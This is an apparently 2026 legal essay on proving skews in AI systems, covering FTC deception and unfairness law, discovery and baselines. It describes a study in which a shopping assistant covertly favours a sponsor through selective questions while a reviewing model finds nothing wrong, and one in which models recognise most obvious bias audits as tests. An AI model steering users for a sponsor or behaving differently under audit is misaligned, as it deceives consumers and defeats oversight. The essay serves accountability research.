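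Most companies promise nothing so specific. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would hold them to an implied promise instead. According to the proposal, AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer that the technology and the company's resources allow, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal would deceive consumers. The FTC is mainly concerned with ideological steering, but Stanford Law School notes that the proposal treats motive as irrelevant, so steering for profit would count too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology would not be a violation in themselves.

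Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucination but objects that the implied promise departs from the 1983 statement. The proposal also has little enforcement history. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes that policy statements are the FTC's least binding tool and that all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The exception concerned a company that exaggerated what its product could do.

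The claim that an assistant implicitly promises undistorted answers is most convincing for shopping advice. Someone who asks an assistant which flight to take reasonably assumes that it is choosing for her benefit, and would want to know if an airline had paid for the recommendation. The claim is less convincing for questions about politics or history, where people disagree about what an undistorted answer would be.

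A company can avoid liability for deception by disclosing the sponsorship, provided that it doesn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service. But disclosure may do little to reduce the skew towards sponsored products. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the 61.2 per cent without the warning.

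Defendants can also use this result to argue that the omission wasn't material. If people choose the same book whether or not they know about the sponsorship, the omission didn't affect their choice. The FTC has two good replies. It can often presume materiality from the nature of the practice. It can also point out that some participants changed their minds about keeping the book once they learned the full story. They included people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels hadn't made the sponsorship clear to them.

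EU law avoids much of this argument. Its directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from hiding paid placement in search results, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the payment would have mattered to anyone. It is unclear whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if nobody says anything misleading. The FTC (1980) set out a three-part test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. The injury to consumers must be substantial, they must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

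The first part suits aggregate skews unusually well. The injury can't be trivial or speculative, but a footnote adds that it may be substantial if the practice "does a small harm to a large number of people". Suppose a shopping assistant guides 10 million purchases a year, and a skew moves one purchase in twenty to a product that costs $4 more and is no better. Nobody would sue over $4, but buyers lose $2 million a year across the 500,000 affected purchases, and the FTC can add those losses together. It doesn't have to identify which buyers the skew affected, whereas many individual claims fail because the buyer can't prove they were affected.

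It is harder to say whether buyers could have avoided the injury. Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 per cent to 1 per cent among the open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero for the two from OpenAI. A company could argue that anyone can type that request. But a customer has no reason to type it unless she suspects bias, and more than three quarters of the people whom the e-book chatbot tried to persuade reported none. The FTC also accepts that some precautions, such as hiring an expert to test every product, are too expensive to expect of consumers. Asking for a table is free, however, so the company's argument will become stronger if the technique becomes widely known.

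The company would also say that sponsorship pays for a free assistant. That benefit is real, but the FTC has tended to count only benefits that come from the challenged practice. Here that is the hidden preference, and a site can earn commissions without hiding them.

Unfairness is therefore consumer law's closest equivalent to disparate impact. Liability is based on the injury and requires neither a lie nor an intent to harm. But someone has to show the injury, and the e-book experiment suggests that this is much harder than showing a change in what people choose.

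### A preference among defensible answers

Is it a wrong for an assistant to always recommend the same one of ten equally good moisturisers? In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real one in all 670 valid trials. In head-to-head comparisons, however, an invented brand needed only a rating about 0.075 stars higher or a price about 7 per cent lower to win half the time.

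Nobody had paid for this pattern. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found a similar one in AI search engines that people already use. In answers to Italian shopping questions, the engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, probably because well-known brands appear more often in the models' training text.

An unpaid preference for familiar brands probably isn't deceptive. The assistant has said nothing false, and many sensible shoppers also choose the familiar brand when they can't see a difference. It would be deceptive if the company had promised to treat all brands equally. It isn't unfair either, since the buyer gets an equally good product for the same price. The makers of unknown brands lose sales, but the unfairness test concerns injury to consumers. The answer could change if the preference made many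 buyers pay a few per cent more for an equally good product, though the company would reply that buyers value a familiar name.

If a manufacturer secretly pays for the assistant to pick its brand in a tie, the recommendations can be deceptive, because customers who believe the advice is impartial are mistaken about something they would probably care about. The case for unfairness remains weak, because those customers still haven't lost anything. The same recommendations can therefore be lawful or deceptive depending on whether there is a contract, which can't be seen from the recommendations alone.

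### Odd eighths on NASDAQ

In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. NASDAQ dealers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, and earned the difference, called the *spread*. William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths, the narrowest possible spread is 25 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought and later sold 100 shares would pay the dealers $25, compared with $12.50 at a spread of one eighth.

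No single quote was unlawful, because any dealer may offer to sell at $20¼. US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors, but dealers can share a habit without agreeing on anything. Christie and Schultz therefore looked for innocent explanations. They compared the shares with similar ones on other US exchanges, where traders used the full range of eighths. They found that neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the gap. They only asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

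Newspapers reported the study in late May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in several of the largest shares, including Microsoft and Intel, began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. This was perhaps the most damaging evidence, since if dealers had avoided odd eighths because of ordinary trading costs, a newspaper article wouldn't have made them stop.

The Justice Department then obtained recordings of dealers' telephone calls, in which some traders pressed others to stop narrowing the spread. In 1996, 24 firms settled with the department and agreed to record samples of their traders' calls. Investors settled a class action for about $1 billion. No court decided whether the missing odd eighths would have proved an agreement without the recordings.

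### Hospital bills that fitted two explanations

Integra Med Analytics, a data analysis company, sued the hospital groups Baylor Scott & White in Texas and Providence on the West Coast under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of what they recover. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital more when a patient has a serious complication. Integra Med compared millions of Medicare bills and found that both groups recorded certain lucrative complications much more often than other hospitals did for similar patients. It argued that the hospitals were exaggerating diagnoses.

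Both suits failed at the *pleading stage*, when a court decides whether a complaint alleges enough for the case to continue. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court had held that claimants must allege facts that make a wrong plausible, and that conduct which fits lawful behaviour just as well isn't enough. Medicare officials had told hospitals there was nothing wrong with claiming every complication supported by the patient's records. In 2020 the federal appeals court for Texas found Baylor's figures consistent both with fraud and with a hospital having followed this guidance sooner than its competitors. The appeals court for the West Coast rejected the Providence suit in 2021 on similar grounds, although the trial judge had let it go ahead.

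These decisions don't bind later courts, and they are hard on claimants. Patient records could have shown whether the diagnoses were genuine, but Integra Med couldn't demand them until its claim survived the pleading stage. Still, the courts had a point, because a hospital with unusually careful clerks would produce the same excess as a dishonest one. A larger sample of bills would only have made the estimate of that excess more precise.

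### Evidence of a separate wrong

The two disputes suggest that, outside discrimination law, a skew usually serves as evidence of a separate wrong, such as a lie, an agreement or a false bill, and a claimant who can show only the skew will probably lose. The NASDAQ statistics were useful because the study had tested the lawful explanations, the dealers' reaction cast further doubt on them, and investigators could then obtain the recordings. Integra Med also showed a large excess, but it did not rule out the lawful explanation.

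The rule also covers the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibet, which could support a deception claim against a seller who had advertised the code as equally secure for every customer. If a claimant shows that a shopping assistant recommends one manufacturer's products far more often than their ratings justify, the company can cite the studies of brand preference as evidence that language models favour famous brands without any payment. A court could then dismiss the claim, as happened with Integra Med's. The claimant would have a stronger case with evidence that the preference began in the month the manufacturer started paying, and a stronger one still with the actual instruction to favour its products.

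Reading individual conversations may not reveal that an assistant has been instructed to favour a sponsor. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, told a simulated shopping assistant to ask customers only about the feature on which the sponsor's product was strongest, and to leave out the rival's best feature. A separate model, which was not told about the sponsorship, then recommended the sponsored product in 70 per cent of 40 cases, up from 40 per cent after neutral questions. Another model reviewed 20 of these conversations and judged every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit, changed no recommendations. The test used invented products and simulated customers, so it provides little evidence of how often real assistants behave this way.

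Pricing software may expose a gap in the rule. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran simulated markets in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Data from a real market could show such prices as clearly as Christie and Schultz showed the missing odd eighths. But if the companies had chosen their software independently, there would be no agreement for the statistics to prove and no telephone calls for investigators to record, even though customers would still pay the higher prices.

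## Obtaining records and getting statistics admitted

Integra Med lost both of its suits without seeing the patient records that could have settled them. If a complaint is not dismissed, the case enters *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require relevant evidence from the other. A claim about an aggregate skew often depends on discovery, because the company holds most of the data needed to measure it.

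### What a claimant needs

Derek Mobley, who brought the case against Workday, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time. One rejection, he says, came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. To show that the software scores older applicants lower, he would need a log of what the software received for each applicant, what score it produced and whether the person advanced. He would also need the applicants' ages, the version of the software that scored them and the settings each employer chose. If the software is a language model, those settings include the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model and that users normally don't see. He would also need permission to run his own tests on the same system.

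Some of the necessary records may not exist. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a lawsuit against CoreLogic, whose software checks prospective tenants for criminal records. CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants whom the software matched to a record, so nobody could work out what share of each racial group it flagged. Statisticians can estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but the defendant can attack the errors in those estimates.

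### What outside tests can show

CrowdStrike could send its 30,250 prompts without DeepSeek's help. A test like that can show whether changing one phrase changes the answers, and by how much under the tester's conditions, but not what a deployer's own instructions do. The models that Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsored flights after the researchers told them to, so querying the same models without that instruction reveals little about a booking site that gives them a similar one. Querying the site's own assistant solves that problem, but it shows only how today's version behaves, not how many customers the skew affected or whether the company knew.

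Hiring software is harder to test from outside. An outsider would have to send fake applications to many employers, who each configure the software differently, and websites' terms of service often forbid this. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithmic discrimination, and other researchers asked a federal court in Washington whether such testing was a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the judge held that merely breaking a website's terms doesn't violate the federal computer crime statute. The website's owner can still close the testers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

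A person can learn even less from their own results. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score from a secret formula at sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the facts that went into it and the score that came out. But he could have confirmed every fact and still not known whether the formula was too harsh on people like him. To find out, he would have needed many other people's scores and records of what they did later.

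### The circular demand for evidence

A claimant seeking records has to show that the records are likely to help prove the claim, which is difficult without seeing them. Cen and colleagues found this deadlock in lawsuits over AI and older automated systems, and call the result the "privatization of proof". They list seven things that companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

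The last three get less attention, but records are of little use without them. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

According to the paper, defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that assesses whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixed sample, in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California appeals court thought that published descriptions and studies were enough. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. It also pointed to a similar program, FST. Independent experts who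 examined FST's code found that it left out some of the DNA data, an omission its documentation hadn't revealed.

The figure of 21 in 24 probably overstates the difficulty a civil claimant faces. These were criminal cases, in which US discovery rules are narrower, and the defendants were looking for an error in a single calculation. Source code also matters less for proving a skew. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and counting sponsored recommendations is far easier than finding a preference for sponsors in those numbers.

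The Workday case is a better guide, and it has gone badly for the claimants. They asked for the applicants' records, which are stored on Workday's servers. Workday replied that the records belonged to the employers, and employers who received subpoenas sent the claimants back to Workday. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order disclosure because the claimants hadn't shown that Workday controlled the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the ruling to Workday's standard contract, under which customers own their content. The district judge then asked whether Workday nevertheless possessed the data. In July the answer was no, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing, as Strydom (2026) explains in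 *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*.

The May order also protected Workday's bias tests from disclosure. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. This rule can be defended because a company that had to hand over bad results might prefer not to test. But it also lets a company learn that its results are skewed and keep the evidence from the people affected. Lawyers whose advice PYMNTS summarises say a company could lose the privilege if it tests mainly for business reasons, delegates the work to outside consultants or shares the results.

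More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday may be right about many of them, since each employer decides which features to switch on. The applicant records are the obvious place to check, but the claimants can now get them only by pursuing hundreds of employers separately.

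Regulators can often avoid this deadlock because the FTC and state attorneys general can demand records before suing. Official reviewers can also count errors that no claimant could. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that for almost two years accused people of fraud without any human involvement. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of these accusations and found no fraud in 93 per cent. But the federal agencies best placed to examine hiring and credit software have given up disparate impact claims, so they have little reason to ask for the logs.

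### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have good reason to resist some requests. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could use the model without paying to train it. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and for what purpose. But the terms can be so strict that access becomes useless. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's developer offered an inspection under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic penalty of $1 million. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible.

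Chat logs raise a privacy problem because they contain the conversations of people outside the lawsuit. In the *New York Times* case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. That order ended in September, and in December the court made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised logs.

Federal rules also limit discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, so companies often argue that a request costs too much. Some of these costs are avoidable. The Michigan agency, for example, proposed to print its records screen by screen and scan the pages, while the other side said a single database query would be enough.

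The objections about privacy and cost are weaker against a statistical claim than against most others, because a claimant doesn't need every record to estimate a rate. A random sample of 10,000 decisions gives the rate to within about one percentage point, whether the system has made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. The exception is data on group membership, because a court can't anonymise records completely and still let an expert link them to each person's race or age.

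### Trading one kind of access for another

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release its source code might offer internal test results and supervised testing instead, and one that won't release its whole database might offer a sample of its logs. They turn this idea into a three-part test for judges.

The judge begins by comparing what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would reproduce the alleged wrong. In a hiring case this might be permission to query the system, the employer's prompt and a sample of applications. The request passes if

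requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

"Benefit" here means what it would cost the claimant to obtain equivalent access independently, and "risk" means the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Finally, the company may propose a safer substitute that serves the claimant's purpose equally well. It may even accept an *adverse inference*, which allows the court to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. (The EU's new product liability rules go further and presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.)

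Suppose the baseline request has a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 3. A request for anonymised logs with a benefit of $800,000 and a risk of $200,000 has a ratio of 4, so it passes. The model's weights would cost $50 million to replicate, which is taken as their benefit, and the company says there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would cost it $500 million. The expected loss is also $50 million, so the ratio is 1 and the request fails. If the chance of a leak is actually 2 per cent, the ratio is 5 and the weights pass by a wider margin than the logs, even though they are much less useful for counting decisions.

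As the example shows, the formula measures how expensive the access is to replicate rather than how much it would help to prove the claim, and its estimate of risk comes mainly from the company. In the opening step, the judge also has to predict what the claimant could prove with records the claimant hasn't seen, which brings back some of the circularity. The proposal's baseline is more useful. It entitles anyone with a recognised claim to enough access to test it, and a judge could adopt that principle without the arithmetic.

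### Keeping old models and logs

A developer can update or withdraw a model at any time, and nobody outside the company can test the old version afterwards. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two studies of sponsored flights. A claimant who tests the current version may find no skew, and if she does find one, the company can reply that this doesn't show the earlier version she used was skewed. Old logs can make up for a missing model, and running the old model on saved inputs can regenerate missing scores. If the company has kept neither the logs nor the model, the claim will probably fail.

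In the US, a company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge order measures to repair the harm. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling a jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

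This duty works poorly for a skew, because nobody expects a lawsuit over an unnoticed pattern. By the time someone complains, routine deletion may have lawfully destroyed the evidence. At the end of each day, Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets in which its Chinook software showed applicants' details to officers, so a man who challenged his visa refusal couldn't see what the officer had seen.

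Fixed retention periods avoid the problem. Federal rules require private employers to keep job applications for a year, and since October 2025 California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. These rules may still not preserve the model, because an employer that rents a model over the internet has no copy of it. A claimant should also ask the developer to preserve the model, though a developer that isn't being sued usually has no duty to keep anything until it receives a subpoena.

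The cost of storage is a weak reason for deleting a model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which cost tens of dollars a month to store. Running an old model is more expensive because it needs suitable hardware and software, but the company has to run it only if a court asks.

### When a judge excludes the statistics

A claimant who gets the records still needs an expert to analyse them, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to exclude unreliable scientific testimony. They may consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, whether it has passed peer review and whether other experts accept it.

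The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires an expert to have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Before the 2023 amendment, many judges let juries decide whether the expert had enough data and had applied the method reliably. The amendment makes clear that the party offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and courts exclude experts only in exceptional cases. Once testimony meets the standard, any remaining faults affect only its *weight*, meaning how much the jury believes it.

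For an audit of an AI system, the rule would probably exclude results from a different model or system prompt unless the expert could show that the two systems behave alike. It could also exclude testimony from an expert who ignored an obvious alternative explanation, such as the industrial setting in the DeepSeek-R1 prompts about Tibet. Broken measurements, like those in Maier and colleagues' first attempt, should be excluded whichever side offers them.

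Sometimes a judge should admit an expert's statistics and exclude only the conclusion she draws from them. An expert who has counted properly can testify that a model treats two names differently, but if her data shows only rates, Rule 702 doesn't allow her to add that the developer intended the difference.

Other faults would usually weaken the audit as evidence without making it inadmissible. The other side can raise a scoring model's error rate in cross-examination, though errors that favour one group are a more serious problem. A lack of peer review, a commercial motive or a failure to test a less obvious explanation would normally be matters for the jury. Selective reporting is harder to classify. If an expert tested 120 phrases and disclosed only the worst results, a judge could reasonably find the method unreliable. Full disclosure would let the other side's expert correct for the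 number of comparisons.

A court can also exclude a sound expert for procedural reasons. Sandvig, the researcher from the computer crime case, was due to testify for people whom MiDAS had accused of fraud. In 2021 the judge barred his testimony because their lawyers had named him as a rebuttal witness and hadn't filed the full report that the rules require from an expert. Cen and colleagues note that few independent experts can evaluate such systems, so a claimant who loses one may struggle to find another.

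## Choosing what to compare the system with

After a judge admits an expert's statistics, the two sides can agree on all the figures and still disagree about which baseline to compare them with. That disagreement can decide the case, because the same figures may show a large skew relative to one baseline and none relative to another. The Supreme Court worked through an example in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977).

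### Fifteen teachers in Hazelwood

Hazelwood is a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis, Missouri. The federal government accused it of a pattern or practice of discrimination against Black teachers. In the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7 per cent, were Black.

The government compared this figure with the teachers working in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county, 15.4 per cent of whom were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city because it was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. In the county alone, the share was 5.7 per cent.

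The calculation is the same as for the coin. On the district's baseline, the expected number of Black teachers is 405 × 0.057, or about 23. The standard deviation is √(405 × 0.057 × 0.943), or 4.7, so the shortfall of 8 is only 1.7 standard deviations and could be due to chance. On the government's baseline, the expected number is 405 × 0.154, or about 62. The standard deviation is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or 7.3, so the shortfall of 47 is 6.5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

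The trial judge had instead compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2 per cent of whom were Black, and saw nothing suspicious. On that baseline, one would expect about nine Black teachers among the new hires. The district hired more, so it would seem to have favoured Black applicants. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison because the relevant group is people qualified to teach. In *Teamsters* it had accepted a comparison with the general population, but only because many people can drive a truck or learn to.

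The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to choose between the two labour markets, or to find a figure in between. Its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, lists questions for him to consider, such as whether the city's policy had already changed its staff by the 1970 census, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in Hazelwood.

Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the answer was clear enough. About a third of Hazelwood's recent hires had lived in the city, and he estimated that a fair process would have produced 30 or 40 Black teachers. Those estimates put the shortfall at between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations. The shortfall exceeds two standard deviations with any baseline above about 6.1 per cent, so the district's statistical defence depended on excluding the city almost completely. Stevens also pointed out that even the district's own baseline left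 it eight teachers short. That smaller shortfall could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of discrimination, but it isn't evidence that the district hired fairly.

The justices agreed that data on who had applied would be very relevant, but nobody had produced reliable figures. For software that screens applications, the applicants are usually the natural baseline, since the software can't reject people who never applied. But an employer also influences who applies. Hazelwood had sent recruiters to mostly white colleges and had not seriously recruited at either of Missouri's two mainly Black ones. If an employer uses AI to decide who sees a job advertisement, the AI has already affected who applies, so the better baseline is the qualified people who could have seen the advertisement.

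### A share of applicants or an earlier share

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective "magnet" programmes at public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The two sides have good applicant data but want different baselines.

In 2013–14, Asian American children were 14.8 per cent of the county's pupils but held nearly half the places in these programmes. Black and Hispanic children were nearly half the pupils and held less than 15 per cent of the places. The school board wanted to narrow these gaps, and from 2017 the district began to screen every fifth-grader instead of waiting for parents to apply, and to consider the poverty level of each child's school. During the pandemic it dropped an aptitude test and introduced a lottery. To enter the lottery, a child needs top grades and a score in at least the 85th percentile on a reading or maths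 test, measured against children at schools with similar poverty levels.

A group of mostly Asian American parents sued. At Takoma Park, which specialises in science, Asian American children had received 45.6 per cent of invitations in the three years before the changes, according to Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026). In the lottery's first year they were 20.8 per cent of those admitted, less than half their earlier share. But they were only 13.2 per cent of the applicants, according to a table in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026), so they were still admitted at a higher rate than average.

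In 2021 the trial judge compared the results before and after the first changes and let the case continue. In 2022 she instead compared the results with each group's share of applicants and dismissed the challenge to the lottery. She adopted the reasoning of an appeals judge in a similar case from Virginia, who had warned that a before-and-after comparison treats the old policy's results as a minimum. If the old policy was itself unfair to some groups, a school could hardly correct it without harming the group that had benefited.

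The parents reply that a school could set a racial target, hit it exactly and escape any inquiry into its motives. Justice Alito objected similarly when the Court declined to hear the Virginia case, arguing that the applicant baseline lets officials discriminate against any group as long as it still outperforms the others.

Both objections are sound, because neither baseline takes account of qualifications. The district screens every fifth-grader, so its "applicants" include children who had no chance of qualifying. In the parents' data, children at the schools with the least poverty needed a maths score in the 93rd percentile for the whole district to enter the science lottery, while children at the schools with the most poverty needed only the 60th. A better comparison would be to calculate from these data how many Asian American children would have entered the lottery if every school had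 the same cut-off. The district could answer that a single cut-off isn't neutral either, since a child who scores well at a poor school may have more ability than the score suggests.

The Supreme Court may not choose between these baselines. It agreed to decide only whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy must show that the group's share of places was smaller than its share of applicants. Federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia also accept other evidence that a policy harmed people because of their race. Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that the parents would lose anyway, because the trial judge also found no sign that the district had adopted the lottery to discriminate. If the parents win, their lawsuit could resume, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Their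 main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the board's on 19 January 2027, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026).

The case concerns intentional discrimination by a government body under the Constitution, so the ruling won't directly govern disparate impact claims against private employers. But the same dispute will arise when companies update their models. Suppose older people make up 30 per cent of an employer's applicants, and an update cuts their share of interviews from 50 per cent to 35. A comparison with their share of applicants shows no skew against them. A before-and-after comparison shows a large drop, and if the jobs and applicants stayed much the same, that is good evidence that the update caused the drop. It is weaker evidence that the new result is wrong, because it can't show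 that the old model was fair.

### Real outcomes and matched pairs

A claimant can look for a skew in the records of real decisions or run a paired audit. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a screening tool. The tool advances half of the applicants with unbroken work histories and a tenth of those with a career gap. Among the applicants, 250 men and 500 women have a gap. The tool therefore advances 400 men and 300 women.

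This difference shows up in the records but not in a paired audit. If an auditor changes "Michael" to "Michelle" and leaves the work history alone, the result stays the same, because the tool ignores names. The career gap is a *proxy*, a feature associated with the protected trait, and paired audits of names miss every proxy that the auditor holds constant.

Records have a different weakness, which is that real applicants differ in many ways. An expert therefore has to compare people who are similar in the relevant features, which statisticians call *controlling* for those features. Without controls, the expert might blame the software for a gap that arose because women applied for more competitive jobs. But a control can also hide the skew. If the employer's expert compares only men and women with the same work history, the difference of 100 people disappears.

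Whether a court should accept that control depends on the claim. It is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, because the tool treats a man and a woman with the same history alike. But it is a poor one when the claim is disparate impact and the claimant is challenging the penalty for career gaps itself. Controlling for gaps assumes that the employer may penalise them, which the employer has to prove under Title VII. Performance ratings raise a similar problem if managers rated older staff too harshly, because comparing people with equal ratings carries the managers' bias into the result.

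The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided with *Essop* in 2017. Prison chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and the Prison Service had not employed Muslim chaplains on salaries until 2002, so Muslim chaplains earned less on average than Christian ones. The employer wanted to compare only chaplains who had joined since 2002, which would have removed the difference. The court held that the comparison should normally include everyone the practice affects, whether it helps or harms them. The Muslim chaplain still lost, because the employer had justified the pay scale. It makes sense to consider justification after the comparison in AI cases too. A company with a good reason for using a feature should have to defend it openly, instead of removing its effect from the statistics beforehand.

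Paired audits are better at showing that a particular feature changed the answer, which is what a disparate treatment claim requires. But the auditor has to choose between real and invented applications. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used invented résumés because real ones differ in education, career path and writing style, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a name. They warn that invented résumés leave out differences in language and style that may correlate with race or sex, so their results probably understate the bias in real hiring.

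### How an audit's design affects its result

Research on charitable aid had suggested that language models favour minority applicants when they rate applications one at a time but penalise some of them when they rank applications side by side. If that were generally true, an expert could almost decide the verdict by choosing the format. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested the idea on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data, so they couldn't pick a favourable one afterwards.

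The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and rating and ranking did not give detectably different results. Being listed first did raise a candidate by about 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This estimated effect is roughly twice the largest difference between demographic groups, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

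The result doesn't prove that the models are fair. The researchers' hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a penalty against Black applicants as large as the largest the charity study had reported for any group, but their lending and triage rankings were not. Hiring ratings were about 0.05 points out of 5 higher for applicants with Black names, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after the correction. Other audits differ even on the direction of bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan audited 14 models and found that the direction reversed between older and newer ones.

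Vohra and Ravikiran caught a mistake in their own work that a court could easily miss. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But they had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. The difference fell to 0.01 points once they compared the same applications. A court should therefore ask to see which names went with which applications, even when an expert describes an audit as perfectly matched.

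Models can also easily recognise many audits. When the researchers showed models sets of identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of the sets as tests of fairness or bias. The models ranked the identical applications equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models identified only 2 per cent as tests. A clean result from obviously identical applications is therefore very weak evidence that a company's system is fair.

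The choice of signal used to indicate a person's group also matters, because a model that ignores names may still react to dialect or to an explicit statement of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals for the same group across 14.8 million prompts. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal.

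Even a paired audit needs a baseline other than zero, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which this happened in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of repeated pairs, depending on the model. Suppose changing the name in a request alters 12 per cent of decisions, and repeating the request with the same name alters 10 per cent. An expert who reports only the 12 per cent would mostly be reporting random variation.

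### When the average hides the skew

Most audits compare averages, but employers usually care about the top of a list. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but one group's scores are 10 per cent less spread out. If an employer interviews only people above a cutoff that 1 per cent of the more spread-out group reach, about 0.5 per cent of the other group will qualify. A comparison of averages would show no difference, even though members of the second group are about half as likely to get an interview.

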